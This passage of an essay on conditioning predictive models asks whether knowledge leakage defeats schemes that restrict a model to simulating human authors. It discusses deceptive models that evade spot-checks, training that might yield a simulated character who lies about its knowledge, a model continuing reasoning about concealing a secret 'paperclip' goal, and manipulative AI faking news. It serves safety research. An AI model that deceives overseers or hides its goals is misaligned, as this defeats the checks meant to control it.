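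| Ask only for human-level work | Authorship, and skill if the user relies on being able to check the work | Defeats the second purpose but not necessarily the first |
| Train on everything, then condition on an earlier date | Knowledge, and authorship through it | Defeats it when the condition is only an instruction |
| Train only on earlier text | Knowledge, through the choice of data | Weakens it where later text or modern post-training gets in |
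| Condition on a world without advanced AI | Authorship | Leaked science does no harm, but the model's view of what is likely can defeat the scheme |

### Predicting today's researchers

In the simplest scheme, the model predicts the work of a human researcher living now. The user trusts the text because a person, not a malign AI system, would have written it. Suppose a simulated safety researcher cites a result in materials science that the real one has never read. The knowledge bound has failed, but some other human found that result, and the report is probably better than the one the user asked for.

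Leakage does more damage when the user needs simulated people not to know something. Suppose the model writes a paper as one researcher and then, in the same conversation, reviews it as another who shouldn't know who wrote it. In Zhang's scenes, four open-weight models still revealed hidden facts after four neutral exchanges, at rates 51 to 71 percentage points above guessing. Running the review in a separate conversation would keep the author's name out of the reviewer's prompt. But both simulated researchers would draw on the same training, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two real people.

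This scheme also has a problem unrelated to leakage. Many researchers now write with AI help, so a perfect predictor of a 2026 paper would predict text that an AI system partly wrote.

### Asking only for human-level work

The rule against requesting anything better than a human would write restricts only the request, so the output can still be much better than what was requested. Simulated ten-year-olds, for example, got more than 95% of their reading questions right.

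This gap might even help with the rule's main purpose, which is to avoid predicting an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues advised users to try less and less likely conditions and stop when the output no longer improves. Suppose a faithful predictor scores 20, 40 and 60 out of 100 when it predicts an average, a good and an outstanding researcher, and 60 is the best it can do. A leaky model might score 60 on the first request. Its user would stop at the average researcher, which gives the model less reason to infer an AI author than an outstanding one would.

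But the model might have scored 60 because it was already predicting an AI system that writes in the style of an average researcher. The user can't tell from the score which of these cases occurred, so skill leakage doesn't prove that the authorship bound has failed, and it gives no reason to think the bound holds.

Some users want human-level work because they can check it. Leakage defeats that purpose, because reasoning beyond the simulated author's ability may also be beyond the reader's.

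### Conditioning a fully informed model on an earlier date

In this scheme, the authorship bound depends on the knowledge bound. The model will predict only people from 1990 if it sets aside everything that came later, including AI systems. Current models don't do this reliably when instructions set the condition. In the forecasting experiment by Li and colleagues, the instruction closed only about half the gap to real ignorance.

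Fine-tuning may work better. Marks and colleagues report that training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. The narrow training had apparently led the model to simulate a nineteenth-century author. This is encouraging, but the number of states is a fact that a model can identify as modern and replace. The result is little evidence that the model's estimates of which wars or inventions were likely also matched the period.

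Researchers don't know which period a model represents when nobody gives it a date. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on text up to 2024 or 2025 with survey answers from 2019, and could not tell whether the models simulated the opinions of one period or a blend of several.

Leakage doesn't remove the other benefit of predicting the past, which is that a prediction can't make itself come true.

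### Training only on earlier text

Training only on text from before a cutoff date holds up best, because a model can't leak what it never learned and can't work out. Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, learned some postwar history, but this matters less for safety than for historians. A model that learned about the division of Germany from a misdated book still doesn't know of any modern AI systems whose behavior it could predict. A stray page written by a chatbot would be more worrying, so a developer who wants a cutoff for safety should first check the training data for text by or about AI systems.

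By that standard, talkie's post-training with Claude is a bigger concern than its misdated books. The post-training may have added few later facts, but it trained talkie to write partly to suit an AI system's preferences. The base model fits the authorship bound much better than the chatbot made from it.

Careful selection of data may also give a model clues about itself. In a comment on the forum version of the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, Jacob Pfau argued that the more developers clean their data, the more it helps a model to understand its own situation. For example, knowing how someone chose the documents helps to predict them. Evan Hubinger replied that such understanding helps in pre-training, but less than in most other kinds of training. If a vintage model worked out that it was a modern AI system trained on old books, it would know the most important fact for the cutoff to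 keep from it.

The main drawback is lost ability. Lucassen and colleagues, in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, warn that removing text about the likely arrival of manipulative AI could leave a model too weak to produce useful research. They also suggest using hindsight deliberately. For example, people in 2035 could take a model trained on text up to 2030 and condition it on researchers having followed a plan that was clearly right in hindsight. The users, not the model, would supply the later knowledge. This still carries some risk, because the model may assign a low probability to anyone having chosen that plan in 2030.

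### Conditioning on a world without advanced AI

Leaked science is welcome in this scheme. If the user describes a war that stopped AI development, and the surviving researchers use a method that real people discovered later, the user loses nothing. The problem is what the model has learned about how likely such a world is.

Let n be the probability, before any news, that the predicted world contains no manipulative AI system. Let c be the probability of the news in a world without one. If a manipulative AI would certainly fake the news, then

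P(no manipulative AI | news) = nc / (nc + 1 − n)

Suppose n is 99% and the user thinks the war had a 10% chance of happening. The user then expects a 91% chance that the prediction comes from a world without a manipulative AI. But the model may have learned enough about international politics to put the chance of war at 0.1%, which lowers the 91% to 9%. Hubinger and colleagues noted this danger, which arises because the result depends on the model's probabilities rather than the user's. They thought users could ask the model for its probabilities when predicting the future, but that this would be much harder for imagined versions of the present.

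Here the model's privileged knowledge of politics has changed who the author is, even though the text may contain no fact that its supposed author lacked. This is a different kind of leak from a character who mentions smartphones.

Lucassen and colleagues used the same reasoning to ask when it is better to predict the results of a plan than to carry it out. Suppose a plan for making AI safe would work in reality with probability c. The user can try it, or condition the model on its having worked and copy the solution. The second option is better if

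nc / (nc + 1 − n) > c, which simplifies to c < 2 − 1/n

At n = 90%, predicting is better for any plan with less than an 89% chance of working, but at n = 50% or below it is never better. The calculation assumes that a manipulative AI could fake anything, so the true threshold may be lower. But the post warned in 2022 that modern training data might push n below 50%, and a fully informed model now has far more reason to predict powerful AI systems in any world that resembles the present.

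### The case that leakage defeats the limit

Restricting whose writing the model predicts was meant to spare users from having to find out what the model has worked out. If the model's own knowledge still shapes what it writes, users are again relying on knowledge they can't inspect.

Readers also can't correct for the leaks, because a forecast that has moved ten points towards the truth looks like any other forecast. When the simulated people never existed, there is nothing to compare the text with. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that such predictions can't be checked directly, and that this would give a deceptive model more freedom in what it writes. They don't trust occasional checks on real cases either, because such a model might recognise a check or act deceptively on the chance that there won't be one.

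Good test results offer limited reassurance because good behaviour may depend on how the prompt is laid out, as it did for several models in Zhang's scenes. Larger models can also leak more. In the Qwen3.5 family, leakage rose from 14 points in a model with 0.8 billion parameters to 83 points in one with 9 billion, perhaps partly because the smallest models followed the scenes less well.

This argument refutes the claim that a model's output can't contain more than its simulated author knew. It is less clear whether it also shows that the schemes are unsafe.

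### A leaked fact is not a harmful aim

A simulated commentary from 1990 that mentions Deep Blue is a bad imitation, but it isn't an attempt to manipulate anyone. The leakage experiments give no evidence that the models leaked in order to achieve something. This is a good reply to the objection that leakage undermines a scheme designed to guard against malign authors.

This scheme fails when the knowledge itself is dangerous. If a character in a thriller explains a working method for making a pathogen, the reader has the method even if the model was only predicting fiction. The same problem affects Cohen and Hutter's argument that a simulated novelist's plan for taking over the world wouldn't work, which holds only if the model doesn't add competence the novelist lacks.

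Training a model to stop leaking could also teach it to simulate someone who lies. Marks and colleagues imagine a base model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to switch to Bob when the Olympics come up, since he really doesn't know about them, or it might learn to simulate an Alice who lies about what she knows.

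A test that only counts leaks would pass both Bob and a lying Alice. Bob is exactly what the safety proposal asks for, but a lying Alice is worse than an Alice who honestly says too much. The training by Ding and colleagues nearly eliminated leaked dates, but it could have produced either character. Marks and colleagues recommend training a model to say that it can't reveal confidential instructions, rather than claim not to know them, so that it doesn't learn to play someone who lies.

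### When only the author matters

Defenders can also give up the knowledge bound and keep the authorship bound, which is all that some of the schemes need. Some evidence suggests that the choice of author matters as much as they think. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example of a dangerous aim in writing about AI. They find it extremely implausible that post-training had taught the model this goal, and think it came from descriptions of AI systems in the pre-training data. The opening words strongly suggested a sinister goal, but the result also shows how easily a model can supply one when the author is an AI.

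The weakness of this reply is that it replaces a bound that often fails in tests with the authorship bound, which almost nobody has tested. The leakage experiments count facts, forecasts and exam answers, but none of them measures how much probability a model gives to an AI author.

The two bounds are also hard to separate in the schemes that condition on something other than the real present. If the user conditions on an earlier date and the text contains later knowledge, that is evidence that the model still gives weight to later authors. In a scheme that conditions on a war, the model's knowledge of politics helps determine whether it predicts a human at all.

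### From chatbots to pure predictors

Most of the leakage experiments used post-trained models, but the proposal was about models that only predict. How far the results apply to predict-only models depends partly on what post-training does.

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about post-trained models. At one end, the model is still a neutral simulator, and any aims belong to the characters it simulates. At the other, the model has its own aims and only plays the assistant. In between, it might have learned a simple mechanism for choosing which character to simulate, such as picking whichever one keeps the user talking.

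The evidence is mixed on whether these models act as pure predictors. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, as a predictor might. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the start of a set of instructions for making anthrax, also outside a chat, it changed the subject every time. A pure predictor would sometimes have continued the instructions. In later forum discussions, some commentators accept that the models of 2025 were mostly simulators but expect heavier reinforcement learning to change this in the models of 2026 and 2027.

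Comparisons with human behaviour show more directly what post-training changes. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured how much probability models gave to nearly 26 million responses by about 208,000 people in psychology experiments. Base models predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it has grown. In the Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

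Post-trained models also give less varied answers, but this doesn't fully explain the result. Binz and colleagues found that a model's most likely answer matched people's choices less often after post-training. If post-training had only made that answer more likely, it would have matched as often as before.

The form of the request matters too. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested three pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 survey questions about the economy. In one task, a model answered repeatedly as a member of some group, such as Republicans, and they compared the distribution of its answers with the group's real distribution. In the other, the model estimated what share of the group would give each answer. The table shows the error for one pair, using a measure that penalises near misses less than large ones.

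| Model | Error when answering as group members | Error when estimating the group's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.643 | 0.347 |

The post-trained model contained good information about the group but used it badly when playing a member. Post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size, while base models shrank them to about 70%. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may be simulating an assistant who is simulating a person, though they say a simpler loss of variety could also explain the results.

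If they are right about the assistant, a chatbot that plays a human researcher already breaks the authorship bound in a sense, because the character behind the researcher is an AI. Asking for an estimate makes the prediction more accurate, but the user then reads an AI assistant's report about people rather than a prediction of what those people would write.

Base models may do better than instruction-tuned models where a knowledge limit matters most. *SimBench* (2025) found that base models were generally more accurate on questions where people disagreed, while instruction-tuned models were more accurate where people agreed. Commentators in 1910 disagreed about whether war was coming, so a base model might reproduce their doubts better than an instruction-tuned model.

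Chatbot experiments therefore probably overstate how badly a pure predictor would imitate people, but this doesn't show that a pure predictor would keep to the limit. Binz and colleagues also told models each participant's age, nationality, education and other details, which hardly improved predictions for any model, including base models. The details may have added little because the models could already see each person's earlier answers. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a description is enough to make a model predict one particular person.

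Outsiders can't settle the question for the strongest models, because developers don't release the base versions. A developer could test its own base model on Zhang's scenes or a set of old forecasting questions, written as documents instead of instructions. It could also train the model to imitate people better. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from human experiments, on tasks it had not seen. It predicted people 0.28 standard deviations better than it had before fine-tuning, so training aimed at imitation can make a model more human-like.

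### Twenty leaks in 10,000 outputs

The best results for strong models are very good. When the scene record only listed the languages a character knew, GPT-6 Sol's leakage in Zhang's test was 0.2 percentage points. At that rate, a user should expect

10,000 × 0.002 = 20

leaks in 10,000 outputs. For ordinary research help, this hardly matters. Twenty drafts would contain something that the simulated researcher didn't know, and the user might never notice or care.

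Leakage matters a great deal when the simulation is meant to keep information secret. Suppose a company uses a simulated employee to talk to customers, and the prompt mentions a merger that the employee doesn't know about. If the leak rate is 0.2% per conversation, the chance of getting through the first 500 conversations without a leak is 0.998^500, or about 37%. With dangerous knowledge, a single leak may be enough to do the harm. For a 99% chance of no leaks in 10,000 outputs, the leak rate would have to be about one in a million. To establish such a rate with 95% confidence, a developer would need about three million independent trials without a leak.

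The 0.2% figure is uncertain. It comes from 576 replies, so it amounts to about one more leak than guessing would produce. Zhang's 95% interval runs from zero to 0.5%, or up to 50 leaks in 10,000 outputs.

The total also depends on whether leaks are independent. Hubinger and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote over similar runs to reduce the influence of an occasional AI author, and the same method could remove occasional leaks from short answers. If each of three runs leaks independently 0.2% of the time, at least two will leak in roughly one of every 80,000 votes. But if an unusual prompt layout makes the model leak every time, the vote won't help. Zhang's experiments with layout suggest this is a realistic worry for some models.

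The figure also excludes silent leakage, because Zhang counted only replies that named the hidden object or place. If hindsight shifts every forecast slightly, there are no separate leaks to count.

### When the model knows more than the experts

In 2023, other people had written down most of a model's privileged knowledge, so a leak usually revealed something a human already knew. A leak can now reveal something no human knew before. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. He found the proof with Claude.

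This widens the gap between what the model can do and what a faithful simulation would show. Suppose a user asks such a model to predict the notes of a mathematician working on the hypothesis in 2025. A faithful prediction would mostly contain partial results and dead ends. If the model's estimate of which approach works affects which one the simulated mathematician tries, the notes will be better than any real mathematician's, even if they contain no facts from after 2025. They might also contain ideas that no human has checked. This weakens the earlier point that leaks are harmless when the model predicts today's researchers.

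Using a faithful simulation would also mean giving up more than it did in 2023, because it would have held back the proof. Hubinger and colleagues hoped that work up to "max human" would be valuable enough. The proof may fall within that level, since 167 years of failed attempts don't show that a large, well-organised team would have failed in five more years. But the safety of a request depends on which author the model assigns the highest probability. For an extraordinary proof dated 2026, as for an extraordinary chess game, an AI system is now an obvious candidate.

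In mathematics, checking the proof is a better safeguard than limiting the author. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026), in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", certified the proof with Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, or on what the author was supposed to know. Hubinger and colleagues thought that relying on machine-checked proofs was unlikely to work, because people don't know how to verify most of what they want from a powerful AI this way. They also worried about flaws in the checking and about harm to anyone who read the output.

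That objection still applies to most work on AI safety. No program can check whether a plan for governing AI is wise, so readers have to judge a simulated expert's plan themselves. The plan may contain ideas that no expert would have had, and nothing in the text would show where those ideas came from.
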